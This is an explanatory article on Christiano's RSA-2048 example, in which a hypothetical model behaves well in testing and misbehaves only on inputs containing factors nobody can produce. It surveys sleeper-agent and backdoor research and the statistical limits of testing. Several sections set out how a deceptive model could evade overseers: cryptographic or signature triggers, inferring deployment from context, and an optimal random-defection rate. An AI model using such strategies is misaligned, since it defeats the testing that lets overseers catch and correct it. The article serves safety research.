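# Predicting what an AI model would do on inputs nobody can produce

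## The RSA-2048 example and what it assumes

Developers usually learn how an AI model behaves by running it on a prompt or in a simulated situation. They can't do this with inputs that nobody can yet produce, even though such inputs may turn up later when the model is in use. They have to predict what the model would do from other evidence, such as its internal workings or its behaviour on related inputs. AI safety researchers study this problem because they fear that a model could pass every test its developers can run and then do harm on an input they had no way to try.

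The standard example comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 post *Worst-case guarantees*. He imagined a model that picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as finding the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. The model behaves badly when its input contains a solution to the puzzle and behaves well otherwise. Christiano concluded that even someone who understands this model perfectly cannot find an input on which it misbehaves without factoring RSA-2048, yet in the real world "this model will eventually behave badly". A comment under Leo Gao's *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a post about models that hide their aims, quotes both the example and this conclusion.

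Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, using many example inputs. The weights don't change after training, so a trained model can be treated here as a fixed function that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input (or the same probabilities, for a language model that picks its words partly at random). Training inputs are all the inputs developers run the model on before release, including tests. Deployment inputs are the ones it receives from users, websites and other programs after release. Instantiating an input means producing the actual text, image or history now and running the model on it. Developers can instantiate every training input because they have already done so, but they may not be able to instantiate every deployment input.

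Christiano was examining a safety method called adversarial training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as generating examples that make the model fail, then training on them. In the version Christiano discussed, a second model, called the adversary, searches at every step of training for inputs on which the first model behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the first model for whatever the adversary finds. If the adversary found every bad input, the resulting model would behave acceptably everywhere. With the RSA-2048 model, the adversary finds no bad inputs even though they exist.

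A model might have such a switch because it is deceptive, meaning that it models the training process and behaves well in order to pass, rather than because it shares the intended aim. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the concern that a model might start to appear aligned in order to get through training before gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can change its aims. Such a model could use a sign that training is over, and the best sign is one its trainers cannot fake. They can fake a date, a news story or a company's login page, but not the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger discussed a model that waits for those factors in an interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. Christiano's point about the search for inputs holds however likely training is to produce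 such a model.

### Easy to multiply, hard to undo

The number N = 3233 is the product of two primes, 53 and 61, which anyone can multiply on paper in a minute. The simplest way to recover the primes from N is to search for them, dividing N by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn. The search can stop at the square root of N, about 56.9, because two factors both larger than that would multiply to more than N. The sixteenth prime, 53, divides N evenly and leaves 61. Finding the factors this way takes sixteen divisions, compared with one multiplication to check them.

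Suppose Christiano's model is built around the number 3233. Its trigger condition, the property of inputs that makes it behave differently, is that the input contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 3233. A text containing "53 and 61" is a trigger, a concrete input that satisfies the condition, but one containing only "53 and 59" is not, because their product is 3127. If an overseer (the people and tools that judge whether a model is safe to train further or deploy) has worked out the condition, adversarial training works because 3233 is small enough to factor. The overseer finds the factors, enters the trigger, sees the model misbehave and trains the behaviour away.

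Even blind guessing often works at this size. Both factors are six bits (binary digits) long, and there are only seven six-bit primes: 37, 41, 43, 47, 53, 59 and 61. A random pick from these is one of the two factors with probability 2/7.

RSA-2048 is 2,048 bits long, so two factors of equal length have about 1,024 bits each. The density of primes gives the number of candidates. Near 2ⁿ, roughly one whole number in n ln 2 is prime. Crasmaru (2026) uses this standard result in *Searching for Primes*, a study of neural networks attempting to factor. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ whole numbers of exactly n bits, so about 2ⁿ⁻¹/(n ln 2) of them are prime. This formula gives 7.7 for six bits, where the true count is seven, and 2,955 for sixteen bits, where Crasmaru's exact count is 3,030. For 1,024 bits it gives 2¹⁰²³/710, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰⁵ primes. Two of these are factors of RSA-2048, so a single random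 guess succeeds with a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰⁵. A machine making 10¹⁸ guesses a second for ten billion years would have a total chance of about 5 × 10⁻²⁷⁰.

The fastest known method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. If N is 3233, for example, the square of 57 is 3249, which exceeds N by 16, and 16 is the square of 4. So 3233 = 57² − 4² = (57 − 4)(57 + 4) = 53 × 61. Nobody finds such a pair by chance for a number hundreds of digits long, so the sieve has to build one from billions of partial relations between numbers. This is vastly faster than guessing factors but still far too slow for RSA-2048.

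### Knowing the condition without having an input

In this version of the RSA-2048 example, the overseer has every advantage except knowing the factors. The overseer has read the exact trigger condition from the model's weights: two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is this 617-digit number.

The overseer can even prove that a trigger exists. By Fermat's little theorem, if an odd number N is prime, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by N. For 3233 the remainder is 1581, so 3233 is not prime, and the calculation shows this without revealing its factors, 53 and 61. A laptop can run the same kind of test on a 2,048-bit number in a fraction of a second. The overseer therefore knows that a trigger exists and could recognise it, but still doesn't have one to run the model on. For some other trigger conditions, even existence is unproven. One commenter under Gao's post suggests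 a model triggered by a text whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Mathematicians expect such a text to exist but have no proof.

More testing does not help. Suppose a second model is identical to Christiano's except that it lacks the switch and behaves well on every input. The two models give the same output on every input that anyone can currently produce, so they receive the same scores from an overseer who sees only those outputs and the same penalties from adversarial training. Those scores and penalties therefore cannot steer training toward the safe model rather than the dangerous one.

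Christiano's example grants the adversary perfect understanding of the model to show that the obstacle is the search for inputs, which adversarial training depends on entirely. An overseer who understood the mechanism and found the switch could, and should, refuse to deploy the model without ever producing the input. It is much less certain that overseers can get that understanding. Another commenter under Gao's post points out that a model could implement the same condition in a scrambled form, and that telling whether two circuits compute the same function generally takes a great deal of computation.

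### RSA-2048 in late 2026

The example depends on RSA-2048 staying unfactored. As of early December 2026 nobody had published its factors, though the records for factoring smaller numbers had advanced considerably in three months.

RSA-2048 is the largest of 54 numbers in a factoring challenge that RSA Laboratories, a cryptography company, ran from 1991 to 2007. People kept working on the numbers after the prizes ended, and 26 of the 54 have now been factored. For more than six years the largest of these was RSA-250, an 829-bit number that took the equivalent of 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. Then on 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, factored RSA-260. (Some of the names give the number of decimal digits and others the number of bits, as Cook explains in *New RSA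 number factored*, so RSA-260, with 862 bits, is larger than RSA-768.) RSA-896, which has 896 bits and is the largest factored so far, was factored on 19 September. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* describes the factoring of an 896-bit number that month by the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis, with help from the company's Claude model. The work took about ten days and thousands of chips, and it produced no faster method of attack. RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896, was factored in November.

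Lu's result also came from making better use of hardware to run an old algorithm. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Lu ran the number field sieve on graphics processors (GPUs) for about 4,900 GPU-days, at an estimated cost of $414,000, and had the factors roughly two weeks after the main computation began. RSA-2048 is much harder to factor than a comparison of bit counts suggests. The usual estimate of the sieve's running time, leaving out lower-order terms, is exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)). By that formula, RSA-2048 needs about 90 billion times as much work as RSA-260, which at Lu's rate comes to more than a trillion GPU-years. The estimate is crude, but it would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude for the job to be feasible.

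Quantum computers are the more plausible route. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers efficiently, but how big a machine it needs has remained an open question. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google Quantum AI estimated that a machine with fewer than a million noisy qubits, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer, could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in less than a week, according to Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days*. The 2019 estimate was 20 million qubits. Existing machines were far smaller than either estimate. IBM's Condor chip, which Jacobs gives as an example in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, has 1,121 qubits.

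Two preprints from 2026 give even lower estimates for breaking RSA-2048. One, from March, estimates about 26,000 qubits and seven months for a machine that uses individual atoms as qubits, according to Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits*. The other, from the Paris company Alice & Bob, estimates 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, according to ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*. It assumes the company's "cat" qubits, which suppress one of the two main kinds of error. All of these figures are for machines that nobody has built, and they rest on different error rates and devices, so they do not form a single downward trend. The Alice & Bob figure is also a vendor's estimate for its own technology and has not yet passed peer review.

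In the last week of November 2026, a rumour spread that an American AI company had already broken RSA-2048. It was not publicly confirmed, and The Straits Times reported that no company had claimed such a result. Anthropic did release a cryptography paper on 30 November, but it concerned two newer encryption standards, not RSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). The Russian article *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that factoring results Google Research published on 25 November do not break RSA either. It adds that even a proven polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the number, might be too slow in practice for keys of this length.

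### The assumptions

When Christiano writes "eventually", he assumes that a factorization of RSA-2048 will at some point exist and become available, as a reply in the comments under Gao's post points out. If it never does, the bad branch of the model never runs, and the model is harmless in practice. The quantum estimates make eventual factoring a reasonable bet, but not a certainty. Jacobs reports that IBM is aiming for a 100,000-qubit machine by 2033. The factors also have to reach the model while somebody is still running it, for instance through a web page or a user's message, so a factorization in 2035 could not trigger a model retired in 2028.

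The model must also be able to tell real factors from false ones. In principle this takes little computation. Storing RSA-2048 takes 256 bytes, and multiplying two 1,024-bit numbers by the school method takes about a million single-bit multiplications, far less work than a large language model does to produce one word. But the model has to do the multiplication. If it reacts to any announcement that someone has factored RSA-2048, an overseer can easily catch it by testing it with a false announcement that contains two made-up numbers of the right length. The example works only if the model would not be fooled by such a forgery. A language model without tools may well get the product of two 300-digit numbers wrong, though it would not if it could run code.

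Finally, the example assumes that the overseer can't get the factors before the model receives them. Before September 2026, no tester had the factors of RSA-260. The day after Lu found them, Gudipati (2026) put the larger one online in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, and now anyone can paste it into a prompt. A model that changed its behaviour when given a factor of RSA-260 would have passed every ordinary test in August and failed an easy one in September. Yet an overseer who suspected this in August could have obtained the factors for about $414,000 and a few weeks of computing, whereas nobody can currently buy the factors of RSA-2048 at any price. If an AI company really had been keeping a fast factoring method to itself, as the November rumour claimed, the assumption would have failed for that company, which could have run the test on its own models while everyone else still could not.

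Christiano called this a "simple but silly example", and nobody in the discussion treats it as a forecast of what a dangerous model will look like. It is a limiting case in which the overseer knows everything about the trigger except the trigger itself. Gao, who often uses the example despite calling it contrived, regards it as essentially the worst possible difference between training inputs and later ones, and expects a solution for it to carry over to the milder differences that are more likely in practice. That is plausible but not guaranteed, because the overseer in the example has a precise description of the trigger condition and would have none for a real future input that nobody thought of.

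## Which inputs cannot be instantiated, and what a claim about them means

The RSA-2048 trigger is one case of a general pattern. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger writes the trigger condition as α(x), a property that an input x either has or lacks. He worries about cases where checking whether an input has the property is easier than generating one that does. For RSA-2048, α(x) means "x contains the factors of RSA-2048". A model with this trigger only has to check the inputs it receives, but the overseer has to produce an input that contains the factors.

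Most properties of a text can't serve as triggers, because the model has no way to test for them. Hubinger assumes that a condition won't change how likely the model is to behave badly if the model has no information about the condition and can't test for it. For example, the model can't tell whether a text's author was left-handed unless handedness leaves some clue in the writing. The overseer can therefore ignore every condition that the model can't evaluate from the input and the information stored in its weights.

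Computer scientists study a closely related problem called circuit satisfiability, which is to find an input that makes a given yes-or-no circuit output yes. A check that a network performs in one pass is a circuit of this kind. No known algorithm solves the problem quickly in every case, but many cases are easy. For example, anyone who understands a circuit that detects the word "banana" knows what triggers it. The clearest examples of untestable triggers come from cryptography, because cryptographers choose problems that they believe are hard in nearly every case.

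### What stands in the overseer's way

With RSA-2048 the obstacle is computation: a fast enough machine would find the factors without anyone learning a new fact about the world.

With other triggers, somebody already has the input and keeps it secret. Digital signatures work this way: the owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The number 3233 serves for a small version. Let the public key be the pair 3233 and 17. A number s is a valid signature on a message m if s¹⁷ leaves remainder m on division by 3233, so 65 is a valid signature on the message 2790. Signing a message of one's own choice takes the private exponent, 2753. It is easy to work out from the factors 53 and 61 and, for numbers of realistic size, infeasible to work out without them. (Real schemes also scramble the message first.)

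A model that stores a public key could behave badly whenever a message carries a valid signature. Its overseer could read the key from the weights but still couldn't sign a message. This trigger is in one way worse than one that requires the factors of RSA-2048, because the owner of the private key can send it at any time. But the overseer might get the private key through a court order or a cooperative insider, and neither would reveal the factors of RSA-2048.

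Nobody can write accurately about future events, but a careful forgery may be enough to test a model on them. A model whose weights stopped changing in 2026 can't confirm that a story about 2028 is true. It can only judge whether the text is plausible and consistent. One of Hubinger's examples is a model that behaves badly when the year is 2030. If the model reads the year from a line of text, the overseer can produce the trigger by typing "2030". The same is true of the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024, which were trained to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully in deployment. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), their cue could be the current year in the system prompt, the instructions that an operator puts before a conversation. The overseer's task is much harder if the model infers the year from hundreds of details that have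 to fit together, such as prices, product names and election results.

The main early experiment on such triggers is *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* by Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024). They found that language models can tell past events from future ones, and that simple classifiers reading the models' activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input) could do so with about 90% accuracy. They then trained models with a backdoor, a deliberately planted hidden trigger condition, that news headlines from after the training cut-off would set off. Further training on examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour removed these backdoors fairly well, and better than it removed simpler ones, though the gap was smaller in the larger model they tested. The models were small even by the standards of 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The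 experimenters could also test with real headlines, because the events were in the future only for the models. An overseer facing a trigger from 2028 would have to rely on forgeries, which fail completely if the trigger includes its own proof of authenticity, such as a newspaper's private-key signature on a 2028 story.

Finally, some situations are too dangerous or too detailed to stage. An overseer could find out what a model would do with a real chance to seize control of a company's servers by giving it that chance, but the test would be as dangerous as the event. The alternative is to use fake servers, which must reply convincingly to whatever the model does. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line, can produce 10²⁰ different histories if it chooses among ten commands at each of twenty steps. It might also request something hard to fake, such as a calculation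 that only a very large cluster could finish in a minute. For the same reason, nobody can use today's computers to stage a future in which computers are far more powerful.

These obstacles can combine, and they differ between overseers. For example, another company may already have stored an input that the first company cannot produce.

### Conditions that may have no solution

Nobody has proved that any text has the all-zero SHA-512 hash from the comments on Gao's post, but mathematicians expect one to exist because there are so many possible texts. SHA-512 turns any text into a 512-bit number. If its outputs behave like random numbers, each text has about a 1 in 10¹⁵⁴ chance of producing all zeros. There are 2⁵²⁰ possible texts of 65 bytes, so about 256 of them should produce it, and the chance that none does is around 10⁻¹¹¹. This isn't a proof, because SHA-512 is a fixed procedure, not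 a random one.

Hubinger's example of the same difficulty is a model triggered by a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. No counting argument shows that such a proof exists. If the conjecture is false, there is no correct proof and the model is never triggered. If the training process penalises a model only after an adversary demonstrates that a trigger exists, this model would escape the penalty.

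Other conditions are strictly impossible. The number 3251 is prime, so no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 3251, and a model that behaves badly only when given such a pair has a bad branch that never runs. A primality test establishes this without a search for the pair. The overseer should probably still distrust the model, because whatever process gave it this bad branch could have given it another.

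All of this assumes that the network's check matches the overseer's description. A network that multiplies badly might accept 53 and 61 as factors of 3251. The trigger condition is then whatever the network computes, and an input can satisfy it even though no input fits the description.

### Questions that only look similar

An input can be unusual and still be testable. Probably nobody has ever asked a model for tax advice in the form of an Old Norse poem, but a tester can write the request in a minute. If a test set lacks inputs like this, that is a reason to write more tests.

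Nor is rarity enough. Suppose a developer plants a backdoor that fires on one random phrase of twenty letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such phrases, so random testing will never hit the right one. Yet an overseer who finds the phrase stored in the weights can simply type it in. If the weights store only a hash of the phrase, as websites do with passwords, reading them no longer gives the overseer anything to type, and the phrase has become the developer's secret. So what separates a rare trigger from an untestable one is whether somebody who fully understands the condition can write down an input that meets it. (How to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to turn up in any affordable sample is a separate problem.)

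A third question is what a model will do after its weights change. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, defines a model as aligned if it produces none of a fixed set of forbidden input–output pairs. The paper proves that, under standard mathematical conditions, no amount of querying can certify that the model will stay aligned after one more training step.

The proof relies on two networks being able to compute the same function with different weights. In a one-number example, the output is w₂ × w₁ × x. With both weights equal to 1, the output is x. With w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 100 it is also x, so no test of their outputs can tell the two networks apart. One training step of size 0.01 then pushes down the output at x = 1. The gradient for each weight is the other weight. In the first network, both weights fall to 0.99 and the output becomes 0.98x. In the second, w₁ drops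 from 0.01 to −0.99, w₂ barely moves, and the output becomes about −99x. Bakman and colleagues use the matrix version, choosing the hidden rescaling so that a single step produces a chosen forbidden output. They also trained language models, including Llama-3.2-3B, that passed standard tests and then answered harmful queries after one training step on a harmless dataset.

This limit on testing resembles Christiano's, but here anyone can type the inputs, and the tester lacks the updated weights instead. An overseer who knows which update is coming can apply it to a copy of the model and rerun the tests, whereas having a copy of the model doesn't help the overseer find the factors of RSA-2048.

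### What makes a claim about an unbuilt input true

A trained model is a fixed function, so it has a definite result for every string that fits in its input, including strings nobody can produce. There are finitely many such strings, so a short program could go through them all, pick out those containing factors of RSA-2048, run the model on each and record what it does. The program would never finish in practice, but its output is already determined, just as the trillionth digit of π was before anyone calculated it.

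That holds for a single response to a single string, but not for everything an overseer might want to know about an agent. Whether an agent would succeed in taking over a server depends on the server as well as the weights, so the weights determine only what the agent would do next after each possible history.

A more practical difficulty is that a huge number of strings contain the factors. They could appear in a news story, a homework question, a line of code or an instruction from an attacker, and the model might respond differently to each. This doesn't matter for Christiano's imaginary model, which behaves badly on all of them. For a realistic model the overseer needs some summary, and the natural one is the conditional probability P(bad behaviour | α(x)), which is how often the model behaves badly among inputs that satisfy the condition. This probability is undefined until somebody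 specifies how likely the different surrounding texts are. Hubinger uses a probability of this form, restricted to inputs drawn from deployment.

The answer can vary widely. Suppose that, when the factors are present, a model behaves badly in 1% of ordinary chats and in 80% of sessions where it can run code. If 95% of the inputs containing the factors are ordinary chats and the rest are coding sessions, the probability of bad behaviour is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 5%. If the proportions are reversed, it is about 76%, even though the model's response to each string is unchanged.

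The overseer also cannot take the surrounding text from a text generator's output. If a generator produced the factors by luck, they would most likely sit in a list of random digits. In deployment they will appear because somebody has factored the number, so they may come with news reports, new hardware and worried questions about bank security. Even for RSA-2048, where the obstacle is computation, a useful prediction also requires a guess about the future.

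The condition that the model behaves badly on at least one input containing the factors avoids distributions, but it is usually too easy to satisfy. If a text already makes the model misbehave, it will probably still do so with the factors appended, for reasons unrelated to factoring. It is more informative to compare pairs of texts that differ only in whether the two long numbers are the real factors or false ones of the same length. If the model behaves well with the false numbers and badly with the real ones, the factors are making the difference.

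### When nothing satisfies the condition

The conditional probability breaks down for strictly impossible conditions. Its usual formula, which Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, gives as the basic mathematical fact about the concept wherever it is defined, is

P(bad | α) = P(bad and α) / P(α).

If no string contains proper factors of 3251, both numbers on the right are zero and the fraction has no value. Hájek objects to treating the formula as a definition, because some conditional probabilities seem well defined even when the condition has probability zero. If someone picks a point at random between 0 and 1, the probability of landing exactly on 1/4 is zero, but given that the point is 1/4, it certainly lies below 1/2. This objection doesn't rescue the claim about 3251, because in Hájek's kind of case the point exists, whereas no string exists whose output could settle the claim.

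A language model used as a distribution over text gives every string a probability above zero, so any condition that some string satisfies also has a positive probability. Conditioning on an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048 is therefore well defined, because those factors exist. Nobody has proved that any string has an all-zero hash, so the conditional probability may be undefined in that case.

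In a footnote, Hubinger handles this kind of uncertainty by replacing the probability with a price. An overseer names the break-even price of a contract that pays $1 if the condition holds and the model behaves badly, with a full refund if the condition is false. For the hash, a price of 90 cents would mean the overseer is 90% confident that the model would behave badly if a text with an all-zero hash turned up. The price is meaningful even before anyone knows whether such a text exists. For 3251, an overseer who knows the number is prime knows the refund is certain, so every price breaks even and the contract no longer measures anything about the model.

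Philosophers have argued over a similar question about dispositions, which are properties such as solubility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links solubility with a conditional, that the thing would dissolve if someone put it in water. Just as a sugar cube that never touches water is still soluble, a model that never receives the factors of RSA-2048 can still be disposed to misbehave on them. According to Vetter's *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*, Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan argued in 2012 that things can even be disposed to respond to the impossible, and their examples include computers disposed to react to mathematical impossibilities.

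Vetter argues instead that there are no impossible dispositions. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so it is impossible for Hesperus not to be Phosphorus. Somebody who accepts impossible dispositions would presumably say that a good astronomer is disposed to make a great discovery if Hesperus is not Phosphorus, but not if Phosphorus is not Phosphorus. These two conditions differ only in which name they use for the planet. Vetter holds that dispositions never depend on names, just as a key's disposition to open a certain door doesn't depend on what anyone calls the door. When a conditional with an impossible "if" part does seem informative, she takes it to be about somebody's evidence, that is, what a person would conclude on the assumption that the condition held.

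Philosophers still disagree about conditionals with an impossible "if" part, but an overseer doesn't need to wait for them to settle it. On the standard theory, which Vetter traces to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, all such conditionals are true. "If the input contained proper factors of 3251, the model would behave badly" is true, but so is the same sentence with "well" in place of "badly", so the overseer learns nothing from either. Vetter's reading by evidence gives such sentences some use, and it fits Hubinger's contract. Under that reading, an overseer who doesn't yet know whether a number is prime can reason sensibly about what the model would do if the number had proper factors.

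Vetter also discusses a fragile glass packed in styrofoam. The glass is still disposed to break when struck, but the glass and packing together are not. Similarly, a model behind a filter that blocks any text containing the factors is still disposed to misbehave, but the model and filter together are not. An overseer has to be clear whether a claim is about the weights or the whole product, especially if other people can run the weights without the filter.

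### Changing the input or changing the activations

An overseer who can't supply the factors can still change the network's activations as if the network had seen them. Hubinger says that overseers need a good understanding of a model's "counterfactual behavior" in situations like RSA-2048. "Counterfactual" has a narrower meaning in the study of causes, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which a table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates with medical examples. At the level of association, we might ask what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. An intervention question is about what happens if someone does something, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. A counterfactual question is about a particular case that has already happened, such as whether it was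 the aspirin that stopped my headache.

All three kinds of question can be asked about the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger's conditional probability is an association, because it measures how often the model misbehaves among deployment inputs that contain the factors, whatever else those inputs contain. If only attackers ever sent the factors, the probability could be high merely because attackers also send other things that cause misbehaviour. The comparison between real and false factors is an intervention on the input. A counterfactual question, in Pearl's sense, is whether a model that saw false factors and behaved well in one recorded conversation would have behaved badly if the factors had been real. Answering it requires no distribution over surrounding texts, since the conversation supplies the text. The question has a definite answer, but finding it still requires the real factors.

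Editing activations is also an intervention, but on a different variable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply Pearl's levels to research on the insides of language models, using refusal of harmful requests as their example. If activations in one layer of the network predict refusal, that supports the claim that one can read refusal off that layer. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate, that supports the claim that this edit changes refusal under the conditions tested. In their view, it does not show that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).

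The same caution applies to an edit that stands in for the factors. Suppose the toy model multiplies the two numbers in its input, compares the result with 3233, and stores a 1 in some activation if they match and a 0 if they don't. The overseer gives it the wrong pair, 53 and 59, and changes the stored 0 to a 1. If the model misbehaves, the later layers respond to that 1. If it behaves well, it might still misbehave on the real factors, because a later layer might repeat the multiplication and reject the wrong pair, while the real factors would pass both checks. The edit might also cause misbehaviour by putting the network into a state that no real input produces, and that misbehaviour would have no bearing on deployment. With 3233 the overseer can find out by running the model on 53 and 61, but nobody can compare the edited state with the real one for RSA-2048.

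Joshi and colleagues also doubt counterfactual claims, which they call largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for some questions about a network, because an overseer can rerun a recorded prompt with a specified edit and the same random draws, and see exactly what that edit would have changed. Their doubt is more convincing when a claim interprets the edit, for example by saying that it made the model "believe" it had seen the factors.

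They compare the general problem to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look, weigh and feel the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, Christiano's model and its twin without the switch behave identically on every input that anyone can currently produce. Reading the weights or editing activations gives the overseer a new way to interact with the two models, and may tell them apart if the overseer can find the right place to look.

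## Why oversight depends on behaviour that cannot be tested

Overseers can run a model on billions of inputs, but there are a few they can't produce. Writers on deceptive models, including Gao and Hubinger, worry about those few for roughly the same reason, which rests on four premises.

1. After release, a model will meet situations that no test could have reproduced.
2. A model can make its behaviour depend on features of those situations.
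3. A safe model and one that misbehaves only in those situations pass the same tests, so a pass doesn't favour either.
4. Some failures are permanent, so overseers can't simply release the model and correct whatever goes wrong.

If all four hold, overseers need some evidence besides test behaviour.

Gao points out that an overseer who could run a model on every possible input would need nothing else, but real testers can only try a sample. However broad that sample is, a deceptive model can misbehave on inputs outside it.

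### What a million clean tests are worth

Suppose an overseer gives a new model a 1% chance of being conditionally unsafe, with a trigger that nobody can instantiate, and a 99% chance of being safe. The model then passes a million tests. Bayes' rule updates the 1% according to how strongly each possibility predicted the result. Both kinds of model were certain to pass, so

P(unsafe | passes) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01.

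The tests leave the probability that the model is unsafe at 1%, and a billion more would not change it, because none could contain the trigger. If one test in 100,000 did contain it, an unsafe model would pass a million tests with probability (1 − 10⁻⁵)^1,000,000, or about 0.000045. Passing them all would then reduce the 1% to about one in two million.

A perfect test record can even be slight evidence that a model is deceptive, because a safe model might make an honest mistake somewhere in a million tests, while a deceptive one might be more careful. If a safe model had only a 50% chance of a perfect record and a deceptive one were certain to have one, a perfect record would raise the probability of deception from 1% to almost 2%.

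The calculation assumes the 1% rather than deriving it. An overseer who starts with a probability of one in a million also ends with one in a million. The argument therefore can't show that any model is dangerous, only that tests of this kind won't settle whether it is.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a lower bound on the error of black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of deployment inputs that do, L the extra harm from a triggered model on a scale from 0 to 1, and m the number of tests. Any method of estimating the deployment risk from these tests has a worst-case expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. If a trigger appears in one test input per billion and one deployment input in ten, with L = 1 and a million tests, the bound is about 0.025. The overseer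 may therefore be off by 2.5 percentage points or more about a risk that is either zero or 10%. More testing starts to help when m approaches 1/ε, but for RSA-2048 ε is effectively zero.

Srivastava also gives a cryptographic example. The model contains a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret, and it misbehaves on any pair (x, y) where applying the function to y gives x. Anyone who knows the secret can take any x and find a y that completes the trigger. Srivastava argues that a tester who can't compute the function can't find a trigger, but concedes that one who can compute it can pick a y and work out the x. An overseer who has read the function from the weights could do this. Christiano's trigger is harder to produce because it requires two primes whose product is a specific number, RSA-2048, so a tester can't pick any two primes and multiply them.

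The proof for this case also has a gap, because a function can be hard to reverse in general and still have easy special cases. In the toy signature scheme with public key 3233 and 17, the number 1 is a valid signature on the message 1, and the same is true for every key of that type. A tester could trigger such a model by entering 1 as both the message and the signature. A designer could exclude pairs like this, so the idea probably still works, but the paper is a single-author preprint and should be treated with caution. The million-test example doesn't depend on the paper.

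### Failures that strike at random

Testing works much better against a model that fails at random. Hubinger considers a model that, at every step, behaves acceptably with the same probability p, independently of other steps, in both tests and deployment. The overseer doesn't know p and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Hubinger calls this uniform prior conservative because it gives a lot of weight to models that fail constantly.

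A model with a given p completes n test steps without a failure with probability pⁿ. After n clean steps, then, each value of p has become more or less likely in proportion to pⁿ. The integral of pⁿ from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1), so the updated density has to be (n + 1)pⁿ for the total probability to equal 1. The chance that the next m steps are also clean is the average of pᵐ over that density:

∫₀¹ (n + 1) pⁿ pᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

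Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one failure in deployment, m/(n + m + 1).

After a million clean test steps, the chance of a failure in the next million is 1,000,000/2,000,001, or almost exactly 50%. After a hundred million clean steps, it is 1,000,000/101,000,001, or about 0.99%. The chance is low only if the overseer tests the model for far more steps than it will later run in use, which is hard to do for a popular product.

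The risk falls quickly if one failure isn't fatal. Hubinger estimates that if a disaster takes d failures, its probability is roughly ε^d, where ε is the probability of a single failure. By this estimate, an overseer with a hundred million clean steps who can survive one failure but not two faces a risk of about 0.01% instead of 0.99%.

The same arithmetic applies to a deceptive model that can't tell tests from deployment and so misbehaves at random. Let p be its chance of behaving well at each step, and suppose it gains only if it behaves well in all n test steps and then misbehaves at least once in the m steps of deployment. Its best strategy is the p that maximises pⁿ(1 − pᵐ). Setting the derivative to zero gives pᵐ = n/(n + m), so the chance of misbehaviour in deployment is m/(n + m), almost the same as before. With n = 10⁸ and m = 10⁶, the best strategy is to misbehave about once in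 a hundred million steps. The model then has a 37% chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, a 0.99% chance of misbehaving in deployment.

The RSA-2048 model breaks the assumption that p is the same at every step. Its p is 1 throughout testing and drops to 0 on any input that contains the factors. If the factors have a 50% chance of reaching the model in deployment, the chance of failure is 50%, whatever n is. An overseer who applied the formula after a hundred million clean steps would calculate a 0.99% chance of failure. Hubinger thinks it may be very hard to guarantee that test and deployment steps come from the same distribution, because a deceptive model would try to detect any difference between them, and the guarantee requires that there be none it could detect.

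### Would training produce such a model?

Training rewards good answers, and there is no evident reason it would produce a model that checks its input for the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger told The Inside View that he wouldn't expect to find such a model in practice. He is concerned instead about models that plan.

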